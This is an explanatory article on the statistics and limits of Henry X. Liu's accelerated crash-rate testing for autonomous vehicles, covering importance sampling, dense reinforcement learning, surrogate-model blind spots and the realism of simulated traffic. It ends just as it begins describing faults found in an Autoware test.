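# Criticisms and limits of Henry X. Liu's accelerated safety testing for autonomous vehicles

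## What does Liu's method measure, and how does it work?

Henry X. Liu is a professor of civil engineering at the University of Michigan and, as of 2023, the director of Mcity, the university's test track for connected and self-driving vehicles, according to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*. He and his colleagues, including Shuo Feng, now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have developed a way to estimate how often an autonomous vehicle (AV) would crash in ordinary traffic.

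The method places the AV in simulated traffic, makes the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, and then corrects the crash count for the added danger. It gives a crash rate, per test or per mile, with a margin of error. A crash here is any contact with an object, at any speed, that causes death, injury or property damage.

### Why crashes are hard to count

The obvious alternative is to test the AV by driving it on real roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how long this would take. Given the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer would have to drive an AV 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. With 100 cars running day and night, that would take about twelve and a half years. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers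 would take about 11 billion miles.

Those figures are for deaths. Police-reported crashes of all kinds are much more common, at 190 per 100 million miles, so the corresponding distances are shorter, at 1.6 million and 65 million miles. Liu's papers usually quote the "hundreds of millions of miles", but they estimate a crash rate, which Kalra and Paddock thought road testing could measure, though slowly. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a changed AV may need a whole new round of tests, so road testing is still too slow for a developer who keeps changing the software.

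Liu and Feng call the underlying problem the "curse of rarity". *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) discusses it alongside the older "curse of dimensionality", Richard Bellman's name for the rapid growth in possible situations as the number of variables increases. Traffic has both problems, because a drive across a city involves many road users making choices at every moment, and almost none of the resulting situations holds any information about crashes. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) shows that if only one data point in a million bears on the rare event, a learning algorithm that uses all the data works from an estimate with at least a million times the variance of one that uses only the relevant points. This result rests on simplifying assumptions that hold best early in training.

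The curse of rarity and the curse of dimensionality each undermine the usual remedy for the other. Importance sampling, the standard statistical method for rare events, makes them more frequent and weights each result to correct for that, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables it alters. Deep learning can handle many variables but learns poorly when the relevant examples are rare. Liu's group therefore alters very few variables and trains its neural network only on safety-critical moments.

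### From recorded driving to dangerous driving

Liu's method starts with the naturalistic driving environment (NDE), simulated traffic meant to behave like real traffic and crash as often. For the 2021 version, Feng and colleagues used recordings from two University of Michigan programmes in which instrumented cars logged positions, speeds and accelerations ten times a second. They kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, on dry roads, in daylight, which left more than 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

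From these they tabulated how often drivers in a given situation chose each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left, a lane change to the right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. Every background vehicle, meaning every simulated road user around the AV, draws its next manoeuvre at random from the table for its current situation. A tester could already let the AV drive in the NDE and count crashes. The count would be sound, but getting it would take far too long.

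The software looks for the background vehicle that poses the greatest threat. At each time step, it scores every manoeuvre open to every nearby vehicle. The score, which the group calls criticality, is the probability that a human driver would make that manoeuvre in that situation, multiplied by the probability that the manoeuvre would end in a crash with the AV. The group estimates the first probability from driving records. The second depends on how the AV would respond. Because the tester treats the AV as a black box, the group uses a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for the AV. In 2021 the surrogate consisted of two standard models from traffic engineering, one for following other vehicles and one for changing lanes.

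Suppose a driver in the next lane cuts in with probability 0.001, and the surrogate model predicts a crash in one of ten such cases. The cut-in scores 0.0001. Easing off the accelerator may be hundreds of times more likely, but it scores zero if it cannot cause a crash. The method manipulates the vehicle with the highest total score. If no vehicle scores above a threshold, which can be as low as zero, all of them behave as they do in the NDE.

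The software makes the chosen vehicle more likely to attack but does not force it to. In the 2021 version, the software draws the vehicle's manoeuvre from the natural table with a fixed probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to the criticality scores. The other vehicles around the AV drive naturally. The group calls the result the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE). In the 2021 highway tests, the software adjusted only five to seven manoeuvres per mile, under 2% of the manoeuvres made by vehicles near the AV.

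### The correction

Crashes in such traffic are far too frequent, so each one has to count for less than a whole crash. Write x for everything the background vehicles do in one test run, P(x) for the probability of that run in natural traffic, and q(x) for its probability in accelerated traffic. The likelihood weight of the run is

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and after n runs in accelerated traffic the estimated probability of a crash per run is

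P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × Σ P(crash | xᵢ) × W(xᵢ)

In practice, P(crash | xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is therefore the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs.

As an invented example, suppose an abrupt cut-in happens in one in a million runs in natural traffic, and the AV crashes in half of those runs. Its true crash probability is then 0.5 in a million. The tester makes the cut-in 1,000 times more frequent, raising it to one in a thousand runs, and carries out 100,000 runs. About 100 of them contain the cut-in, and about 50 end in a crash. The tester gives each crash a weight of 1/1,000, so 50 crashes add up to 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 100,000 runs gives 0.5 in a million, which matches the true probability. In natural traffic, it would take about 100 million runs to see 50 crashes.

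A real run has many time steps, and its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Steps where the software changed nothing contribute a factor of 1. Two manoeuvres that were each 1,000 times more frequent than in natural traffic reduce the weight to one in a million. If the chosen vehicle could have cut in at a given step but did not, that step contributes a factor above 1, because not cutting in is less common in accelerated traffic than in natural traffic.

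The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q(x) is greater than zero for every x that can occur in natural traffic and can lead to a crash. If the accelerated traffic never contained a particular kind of braking that always made the AV crash, those crashes would be missing from the sum and no weight could account for them. The probability ε prevents this by always giving the chosen vehicle some chance of drawing from the natural table, so whatever is possible in the NDE stays possible in the NADE.

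### What dense reinforcement learning adds

In 2021 the group set by hand how strongly to favour dangerous manoeuvres. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used a neural network to set this instead. At each critical moment, the network outputs the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the most threatening vehicle makes its dangerous manoeuvre.

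The network learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. It gets no reward for a run without a crash and a penalty for a run with one, and the penalty grows with the run's likelihood weight. Feng and colleagues derived this rule from the formula for the variance of the crash-rate estimate, so keeping the penalties low also keeps that variance low.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because nearly all its training data come from uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning (D2RL) deletes the moments when no available manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins the remaining moments as if they were consecutive. The group first tried this on a simpler problem, steering the eight vehicles nearest the AV on a three-lane highway to make the AV crash as often as possible. D2RL removed 99.3% of the time steps and 80.5% of whole episodes. The network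 trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while the one trained on all the data made no progress. A theorem in the paper shows that deleting truly uncritical moments leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and never increases its variance.

These deletions affect training only. During a test, the AV still drives through all the uneventful stretches, and the saving comes from importance sampling. Michigan Engineering describes the approach as getting rid of the long spans in which other road users behave responsibly, which is easy to misread as applying to tests too. D2RL makes it possible to learn a good q(x) in traffic too complicated for hand-made rules.

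### The results of 2023

Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of traffic by counting the runs each needed before the relative half-width fell to 0.3. The relative half-width is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate, so 0.3 means a margin of plus or minus 30%, here at 90% confidence. Reaching that margin in natural traffic takes about 30 crashes, by Kalra and Paddock's formula for road tests.

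| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in accelerated traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 1.9 × 10⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁴ | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10³ | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.91 × 10⁶ | 3.76 × 10³ | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Mcity urban test track, real car | 2.1 × 10⁷ | 117 | about 180,000 |

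The tests in the first row covered roughly 47 million simulated miles in natural traffic and 23,000 in accelerated traffic. The AV crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of runs in natural traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ of runs in accelerated traffic. Crashes were therefore about 20,000 times as frequent in accelerated traffic, and each counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash in the estimated crash rate. The number of tests fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes were weighted unevenly, and an average takes longer to stabilize when some crashes count for much more than others.

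For this highway the group could also test the correction directly, because it had simulated both kinds of traffic, with 234 million natural runs and 3.15 million accelerated ones. After weighting, the crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, and so did the breakdown by type and severity of crash. This is good evidence that the weighting works where it can be checked. However, multiplying the crash rate by the number of natural runs gives only about 37 crashes, which is enough to confirm the total reasonably well but rather few to confirm a breakdown into types.

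In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on real, empty roads among virtual traffic from a simulator. The virtual vehicles followed a simplified behaviour model, and the car received their positions by radio, bypassing its perception. The paper's abstract gives the speed-up as a factor of 10³ to 10⁵. Only the two track tests reached the upper end of that range, while the simulations in the table had speed-ups of about 900 to 2,400.

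### What "unbiased" refers to

The group's papers describe the crash-rate estimates as unbiased, which the 2023 paper defines as having "the same mathematical expectations as those from NDE", the simulation of natural traffic. If drivers in the NDE cut in front of other cars half as often as real drivers do, accelerated testing will still reproduce the NDE's crash rate, only much faster. Feng and colleagues extend their conclusions to real roads because the NDE is derived entirely from recorded driving. This extension rests on an empirical claim about the simulator, and the theory of importance sampling provides no support for it.

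The group has since proposed a two-part assessment, run by independent testers, that includes this estimate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) paired a Driver Licensing Test, which checks for collisions in set scenarios, with a Driving Intelligence Test, which uses accelerated traffic to estimate a crash rate for the AV's operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it is meant to drive). In October 2026, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised the method and renamed the first test the Behavioral Competency Test. In the companion paper, *Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a newer version of Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies in simulation and crashed 3.01 × 10⁻³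 times per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate.

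## Can the crash-rate estimate be wrong even if the simulation is right?

Even if the NDE were perfect, with simulated drivers that behaved like real ones and crashed exactly as often, a single run of the accelerated test could still give a crash rate far from the true one. The test would be unbiased for real traffic, but this means its estimates would be correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, and a tester normally runs it once. A large error is especially worrying when the run also shows a small margin of error.

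### How many crashes the estimate rests on

When every crash counts equally, the relative half-width of the confidence interval depends almost entirely on the number of crashes. At 90% confidence, it is about 1.645/√N for N crashes, which falls to 0.3 at N = 30. This explains the figure of 1.9 × 10⁸ natural-traffic tests for the two-lane highway, since that many tests produce about 30 crashes at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test.

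The same multiplication for accelerated traffic gives 9.1 × 10⁴ × 3.21 × 10⁻³, or about 290 crashes. Feng and colleagues do not report this count, but it follows from their figures. It is nearly ten times the number of crashes needed with equal weights, which implies that the standard deviation of the weights was roughly three times their mean. A minority of the crashes therefore accounted for much of the estimate.

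The tester calculates the crash-rate estimate and its half-width from the same crashes. If the sample is missing the most heavily weighted crashes, both numbers come out too small. Unequal weights do no harm once those crashes are in the sample, because the half-width then takes them into account.

Long trips may make this worse, because a run's weight is calculated by multiplying together a factor for every moment the software altered. On the three-lane highway, the group needed about 18,000 km of accelerated driving when each test was 400 m or 4 km long, and about 45,000 km when each was 25 km long. The distance needed in natural traffic was about the same for all three test lengths.

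### When the sampler misses a way to crash

The main published criticism comes from a group at Carnegie Mellon, Columbia and Tongji universities. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that importance sampling on a black-box system can underestimate a rare risk without any of the usual diagnostics showing a problem. The paper criticizes black-box methods as a class, naming the cross-entropy method, which tunes the sampling distribution step by step, and multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. It came out two years before D2RL and does not critique it.

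Their argument relies on what they call dominating points. A system can usually fail in several separate ways, and the most likely version of each is its dominating point. A sampler that covers all of these points gives a reliable estimate. If it misses one, the sample looks as if the system could not fail in that way.

They prove this for a very simple case. A single quantity X follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The tester samples from a normal distribution centred on γ, which targets the first failure region and neglects the second. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller version. As γ grows and failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially. Yet unless the number of samples also grows exponentially,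 the estimate is very probably close to the probability of the first region alone, and the measured relative error stays modest.

For example, when γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the true failure probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, and five-sixths of it comes from the ignored region. After about 140 samples, the tester would typically get an estimate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the true value, with a relative half-width of 0.3. The estimator is still unbiased, but each sample has only about a 1.5 in 100 trillion chance of landing in the ignored region.

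The theorem assumes one variable, two failure regions and a sampler with no safeguard. Liu's sampler has a safeguard, ε, the probability of natural driving, which Liu and colleagues say is meant to reduce the effect of the surrogate's errors. A crash that the surrogate fails to predict is therefore never as improbable as in the theorem, but it is still about as rare as in ordinary traffic, where testing was too slow.

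The D2RL network can leave a total probability of as little as 0.001 for everything the chosen vehicle might do other than the manoeuvre the surrogate has picked as dangerous. If the surrogate has picked the wrong manoeuvre, the truly dangerous one could at that moment be about a thousand times rarer in testing than in natural traffic.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AV has a true crash rate of 10⁻⁶ per test. Crashes that the surrogate predicts account for 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ of that rate, and the accelerated traffic makes them 1,000 times more frequent. Crashes that the surrogate does not predict account for the other 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ and stay at their natural rate.

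In 100,000 tests, about 60 foreseen crashes occur, each with a weight of 1/1,000. They give an estimated crash rate of 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative half-width of 0.21, well below the limit set by the stopping rule. The expected number of unforeseen crashes is 0.04, and each would have a weight of 1.

| Unforeseen crashes in 100,000 tests | Probability | Estimated crash rate | Relative half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
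| None | 96% | 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.21 |
| One | 3.8% | 10.6 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1.6 |
| Two or more | 0.08% | 20.6 × 10⁻⁶ or higher | about 1.1 or lower |

So 96 testers in 100 would report a crash rate 40% too low, with an interval that excludes the true rate. Most of the others would report about ten times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased, because that only requires the average over all testers to equal the true rate.

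The estimate is unbiased when the tester fixes the number of tests in advance, but the stopping rule biases it downward. A tester who stops at a half-width of 0.3 will stop early if no unforeseen crash has occurred and continue for millions of tests if one has. The long runs give estimates near the true rate, which are not high enough to offset the many low estimates from short runs. The average reported rate is therefore only a little above 0.6 × 10⁻⁶.

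Unforeseen crashes also limit the real speed-up. In this example, estimating the full crash rate to within 30% would take about 12 million accelerated tests, compared with 30 million in natural traffic, a speed-up of 2.5 times. In general, if a share s of the crash rate comes from crashes left at their natural frequency, the real speed-up cannot exceed 1/s. For a real speed-up of 2,000, crashes that the surrogate fails to predict can therefore make up at most 1/2,000 of the crash rate.

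The 2023 results could contain an error like this, though the group's comparison with natural traffic makes one as large as 40% unlikely for the two-lane highway. That comparison rests on roughly 37 natural crashes, which gives it a margin of about 27%. A shortfall of 40% would probably have shown up, but one of 10 or 15% could easily have been missed. The comparison also covers only one simulated AV on one simple road, and a tester who could run the same check for every new AV would have little need for acceleration.

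### What the group has found about its own method

The 2023 paper reports one case of underestimation, which arose in training the network. The natural method is "on-policy" training, in which the network learns from tests that it controls itself. When Feng and colleagues tried this, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished environment underestimated the AV's crash rate. They attribute this to the network getting no data on crashes caused by manoeuvres it never selects. Worse, the network can lower its penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate.

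To remedy this, they collected the training data with a fixed rule. The most threatening vehicle makes its dangerous manoeuvre with probability 0.01 and otherwise drives naturally, whatever the network has learned so far. They proved that the ideal rule would change during training and acknowledged that theirs is not ideal, but it worked in all their experiments. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1 generally worked too. With the fixed rule, the estimate agreed with the crash rate in natural traffic.

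The fixed rule solves the problem that training introduced, but not the problem with the surrogate, because it still relies on the criticality score to choose the vehicle and the manoeuvre. The group requires any such score to flag every truly critical moment. They chose one that looks ahead about one second and is meant to overstate the danger, which makes it less likely to miss critical moments.

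They also have some direct evidence that the surrogate need not match the AV closely. They tested a second AV model in the environment trained for the first, without retraining it, and still got an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster than in natural traffic. But this was only one more simulated model, and the argument above concerns AVs that fail in ways the surrogate does not.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which Feng co-wrote at Tsinghua University without Liu, states that NADE may underestimate an AV's crash rate if the AV is unsafe in situations where the surrogate is safe. To demonstrate this, Yang and colleagues built a NADE around a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the AV under test. The estimate did not converge to the crash rate they had measured in natural traffic. They had built this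 NADE the same way as the 2021 version, which suggests that the chance of natural driving is not enough protection by itself.

Today's AVs give some reason to expect such mismatches. The 2025 version of the assessment uses a model of human driving as the surrogate. Yet Liu and colleagues warn that learned driving systems fail unpredictably, in routine driving as well as in rare situations, and cite a finding that over 90% of AV crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. A human-like surrogate might predict some of those crashes, but not a sudden misjudgement on an empty stretch of road, and making other drivers more aggressive would not help testers find that kind of failure sooner.

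### Several surrogates instead of one

The obvious fix is to use more than one surrogate. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, co-authored by Feng and Liu, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) call relying on a single surrogate a "huge risk", though mainly to the test's efficiency. They studied an overtaking scenario in which a background vehicle follows a slower one in the left lane and may cut in front of the AV, which is passing on the right. The software drew the dangerous manoeuvres from an equal mixture of three surrogates with different driving styles, so a danger had to show up with only one of them.

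The wider coverage made the test slower. The researchers needed 6.76 million tests to reach a half-width of 0.3, compared with 121 million in natural traffic. That is a speed-up of about 18 times, or 14 on average when they reshuffled the results. They attribute the drop from the 2021 speed-ups to the mixture, which trades efficiency for robustness.

They recovered much of this with control variates, a standard way of reducing noise. The tester takes a quantity that tends to rise and fall with the test result and whose average is already known, subtracts it from each result, then adds the known average back. Here the quantities come from the three surrogates' sampling distributions. They used regression on the test results to set how much of each quantity to subtract, separately for runs with one altered moment, two altered moments and so on. This cut the number of tests by a further factor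 of 11 in the main experiment, or 7 on average after reshuffling. The average factor was about 10 across a range of other AV models.

In an earlier and simpler version, *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of tests needed from 55,000 natural ones to 385 accelerated ones, and then to 12 with control variates, at a stricter half-width of 0.1. By the arithmetic above, about one natural run in 200 ended in a crash, so crashes were hardly rare. The 12-test result also shows the danger of judging a test by its measured error alone. Control variates reprocess results that the tester already has, so they cannot add a crash that never occurred. A tester who stops after 12 runs has almost no chance of seeing a failure that all three surrogates missed.

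The method in the 2024 paper fits the mixture to the AV. It starts with equal shares for the three surrogates. A learning algorithm then estimates how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash with this AV, concentrating on situations where its estimate differs most from the surrogates'. The software uses these estimates to recalculate the shares. For an AV identical to the first surrogate, it gave that surrogate a share of 95%. The learning took 35,000 to 49,000 tests per AV, a small number compared with the millions that followed.

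Yang and colleagues tried this on three AVs, one of them a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The equal mixture was 27 to 36 times faster than natural traffic. The fitted mixture was 43 to 46 times faster, so it needed 22 to 38% fewer tests than the equal one. All the estimates agreed with those from natural traffic, even for the neural network, which did not exactly match any surrogate. This is the best evidence so far that the repair works. But the proof that the learning converges assumes that the surrogates, taken together, flag every situation that is critical for the AV. Yang and colleagues say the surrogates must be diverse enough to ensure this, but they offer no way to check whether they are when the AV's failures are unknown.

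Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the crash rate rather than estimating the rate itself. They first train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, erring on the side of too large, and then sample that region with all its dominating points covered. A mistake in the first step then makes the AV look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than making it look less dangerous. The bound is guaranteed only if anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. A driving system that brakes for a violent cut-in but misreads a gentle one would break that condition. Arief, Cen and colleagues later noted in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) that upper bounds are of little use for comparing AVs with similar crash rates, and proposed a less conservative estimate that gives up the guarantee.

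*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo, 2024) uses a sampler that keeps updating its estimate of where the AV performs badly. On real AV data, it found 10 times as many problems as ordinary importance sampling, and its failure-rate estimates had a sixth of the variance. The baseline was not Liu's method, so we can infer little about D2RL from the comparison, but the results support the view that a sampler should learn from the AV it is testing.

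### How large is the speed-up?

Only the track tests reached the upper end of the 2023 paper's speed-up range, and the group had simplified the traffic for those tests. With the full traffic model, Feng and colleagues expected to need around 10⁴ laps of the track instead of 10⁷, a speed-up of about 1,000. That was still too many laps for a university group to drive, so they replaced the full model with randomized versions of two standard traffic models. The speed-up they had expected from the full model was similar to those in simulation. The most similar simulation, a three-lane highway with 4 km per test, needed 4,500 tests and gave a speed-up of 2,100.

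Nobody drove the 25 million natural laps in the comparison. That number must have been calculated, and the usual calculation divides 30 crashes by the crash rate. If that rate came from the accelerated test, any crashes the test missed would make the rate too low and overstate both the number of natural laps and the speed-up. The track tests were also too short to catch such crashes. The highway test ran for 156 laps, so a failure that the method did not make more frequent would have to occur in about one lap in 50 for the test to have a 95% chance of revealing it.

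The evidence therefore better supports a speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,000 times for a simulated AV whose crashes the surrogate predicts. This figure is based only on the number of tests and excludes the training, which ran on a 500-core cluster. With several surrogates, in a different and narrower scenario, the speed-up was between 14 and 46 times, or around 90 with control variates.

The newest results do not show which of these figures would apply to a good AV, because Liu and colleagues have not yet published a test of a real driving system as safe as the average human driver in their data. At the crash rate they measured for Autoware, 30 crashes take only about 10,000 miles of natural simulated traffic, so a tester could simply count them. For an AV as safe as that average driver, 30 crashes would take about 10 million miles.

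## Is the simulated traffic realistic, and can it reveal unknown dangers?

The likelihood weight corrects only for the danger the tester adds, so any error in the simulated traffic carries over into the estimated crash rate. Suppose an AV would have ten crashes in 10 million miles of real traffic, six of them with drivers who run red lights. If simulated drivers run red lights only half as often as real ones, the estimate will approach seven crashes. Further tests would only narrow the margin of error around seven.

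Such errors are easy to make because dangerous driving is so rare. Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that the probability of a safety-critical behaviour may be around one in a million, so even a small absolute error could undermine the simulation. An error of that size would either double the behaviour's simulated frequency or remove it entirely. They judged that deep-learning models of dangerous behaviour were still far from accurate enough, and that errors in modelling behaviour make simulations differ from reality.

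### Traffic built from recordings

In the highway tests of 2021 and 2023, background vehicles behaved like drivers in recorded traffic. The recordings describe ordinary driving well, but the 2021 version used only about 14,000 lane changes. If a kind of reckless cut-in never appears among them, it could still make up as many as one in 4,700 lane changes (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or it could be a thousand times rarer. The crash rate may depend on how common such cut-ins are, which cannot be determined from the recordings.

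The 2023 model also limited how background vehicles could move. Feng and colleagues capped braking at 4 m/s² and assumed that every lane change takes one second, though they note that the method also works with more realistic manoeuvres. In 2026, Liu and colleagues put the braking limit on a dry road at about 7 m/s² and cited 3.6 to 8.1 seconds as the middle range of human lane changes. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 113 metres to stop at the lower braking rate and 64 metres at the higher one, so an AV that follows too closely would never face a true emergency stop in this simulation. An AV that handles normal lane changes well might also crash when a car changes lanes in one second. These errors push the crash rate in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

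The way manoeuvres combine is simplified too. The probability of a run is

P(x) = P(s₀) × Π P(uₖ | sₖ)

where s₀ is the starting state, sₖ is every vehicle's position and speed at step k, and uₖ is what the background vehicles do at that step. Each manoeuvre thus depends only on current positions and speeds. A driver who has been looking at a phone for two seconds will probably go on looking at it, but positions and speeds do not reveal this. If the software draws a fresh manoeuvre every tenth of a second, long lapses of attention can become much rarer than they are on real roads.

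In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on vehicle paths recorded at roundabouts in Ann Arbor and Germany. They added components that adjust how often near collisions become crashes, so that crashes match real-world frequencies. The simulation reproduced the rate, types and severity of real crashes, as well as near misses, speeds, distances and yielding. Near misses and yielding are useful checks because they concern what drivers do before a crash. But the evidence comes from roundabouts, and according to the group's 2025 account, a different model supplied the traffic for its crash-rate test of Autoware.

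### Adding human error

For that test, Liu and colleagues used standard traffic formulas in TeraSim, their open-source simulator. The Intelligent Driver Model sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast the gap is closing. They took its parameters from two earlier studies of recorded US driving. They left LC2013, the formula for lane changes, at its default settings. Drivers who follow these formulas do not crash, so they added a "human error model" in which drivers sometimes overlook things.

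In Part I of the 2026 version, each vehicle has some probability at each time step of neglecting one of its six nearest neighbours for a certain time. In the 2025 description, drivers can also overlook traffic lights and signs. A driver who overlooks a car in the next lane may cut in front of it, and one who overlooks a red light may drive into cross traffic. Because each lapse lasts for a while, this model represents inattention better than one that samples every manoeuvre independently.

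However, inattention explains only some real crashes. Liu and colleagues cite a US survey that attributes about 41% of crashes to recognition errors such as inattention, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor vehicle control and 7% to sleep. The model they describe contains only neglect, and they tune it until the crash totals are right, so neglect has to account for crashes caused by speeding, misjudged gaps and skids. The difference could matter a great deal for an AV, because an inattentive driver tends to carry on steadily, while a speeding driver arrives sooner than expected and may brake hard.

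The tuning works on crash types. Write Aₖᵢ for the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and Rₖ for the frequency of that type in crash records. The software looks for factors Iᵢ, between 0.5 and 2, that bring

Σᵢ Aₖᵢ × Iᵢ

as close as possible to Rₖ across all crash types. It then multiplies the probability of each error by its factor. This assumes that making an error twice as common doubles the crashes it causes. Liu and colleagues say this holds only for small changes, so they rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment until the crash types match.

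The 2026 papers leave some doubt about the rest of the traffic model. Part I attributes ordinary driving behaviour to the group's earlier data-based methods and does not say that the test used the standard formulas. But Part II reports the same crash rates as the 2025 paper, to three digits, so it is unclear whether the test used the data-based methods or the formulas.

### Checking the traffic against crash records

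Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan records from 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's. Liu and colleagues say this confirms that the NDE is realistic. But they had tuned the simulated drivers' error rates to Michigan crash records from the same years, so the close agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. A harder test would be to predict data not used in the tuning, such as impact speeds, near misses or crashes in another city.

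The simulated crash rate also depends on which records the group uses for tuning. Tuning to the national rate given in the 2023 paper, 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, would have produced simulated drivers who crash about a third less often. Police records also miss many minor bumps, whereas the group's tests count contacts at speed differences below 5 mph. If the group matched all simulated contacts to police-reported crashes, its simulated drivers have too few minor collisions.

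A simulation could match real crash totals perfectly and still misrepresent how crashes unfold. In an invented example, drivers in one simulation turn dangerously across oncoming traffic ten times per million miles, but early enough that the other driver avoids a crash nine times in ten. In a second simulation they do so only twice per million miles, but so late that the other driver avoids a crash only half the time. Both simulations have one crash per million miles. An AV that crashes in 1% of the early turns and 40% of the late ones would crash 0.1 times per million miles in the first simulation and 0.8 times in the second, and a tester couldn't tell from crash totals which rate to trust.

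People may also drive differently around an AV. Liu and colleagues warn that an AV that brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect may cause rear-end crashes. But in their simulation, a driver behind the AV reacts properly except during chance lapses of attention. The published description doesn't mention lapses or slow reactions becoming more likely when the AV does something surprising. This could affect the result for Autoware, which over-reacted in about four out of five cut-in cases in the 2026 competency test. The simulation may still reflect some human driving near AVs, because one of its two sets of car-following parameters comes from data recorded by Waymo's AVs.

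Ordinary traffic is the least-checked part of the simulation. The group presents the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but acknowledges that it has no real-world data to compare them with. Mcity is a closed test track, so it has no everyday traffic to record. These quantities affect how often vehicles come close enough to endanger one another, and matching crash totals does not show that the simulated values are right. Both the 2025 and 2026 papers call it a significant challenge to simulate human driving accurately over long periods.

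### What the simulation leaves out

A standard scheme divides driving scenarios into six layers. Feng and colleagues say their 2023 study mainly covers two of them, moving objects and road geometry, and that large-scale data and expert knowledge could extend it to others, such as weather. The later tests add traffic signals but still cover a narrow range of conditions.

| Layer | 2023 study | Autoware test, 2025 and 2026 |
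|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | Varied | Streets, intersections and roundabouts at Mcity |
| Road furniture and rules | Not a main focus | Traffic lights and signs |
| Temporary changes and events | Not a main focus | None described |
| Moving objects | Surrounding vehicles | Surrounding vehicles |
| Environmental conditions | Not a main focus | Daytime, sunny or cloudy |
| Digital information | Not a main focus | None described |

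The speed limit in the Autoware test was 30 mph. Such restrictions are legitimate if the AV will drive only under those conditions, but the crash rate does not measure safety in rain, in darkness or on faster roads.

The omission of pedestrians is more surprising. The group describes only vehicles in the Driving Intelligence Test's traffic, so the test's crash rate apparently leaves out collisions with pedestrians. Pedestrians do appear in the separate competency test, where Liu and colleagues found that Autoware hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, its worst result.

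Temporary changes to roads are harder to exclude by definition, because roadworks can appear on any road on a sunny day. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A simulation without road closures could not have revealed this fault. Waymo said that there were no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would not have registered it either. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, so a company can have a good crash record and still have this kind of failure.

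### The Autoware test

Liu's group says that the Driving Intelligence Test also uncovers "unknown unsafe" events, dangers that nobody thought to test for. Its evidence is the Autoware test, run on a simulated Mcity with six signalized intersections and three roundabouts. Liu and colleagues multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, capping the result at 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. Each lap started with randomly placed traffic and ended when the AV crashed or completed the route. They ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on cloud servers.

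The estimated crash rate is 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or about one crash every 330 miles. The AV had head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. The group also describes three faults.

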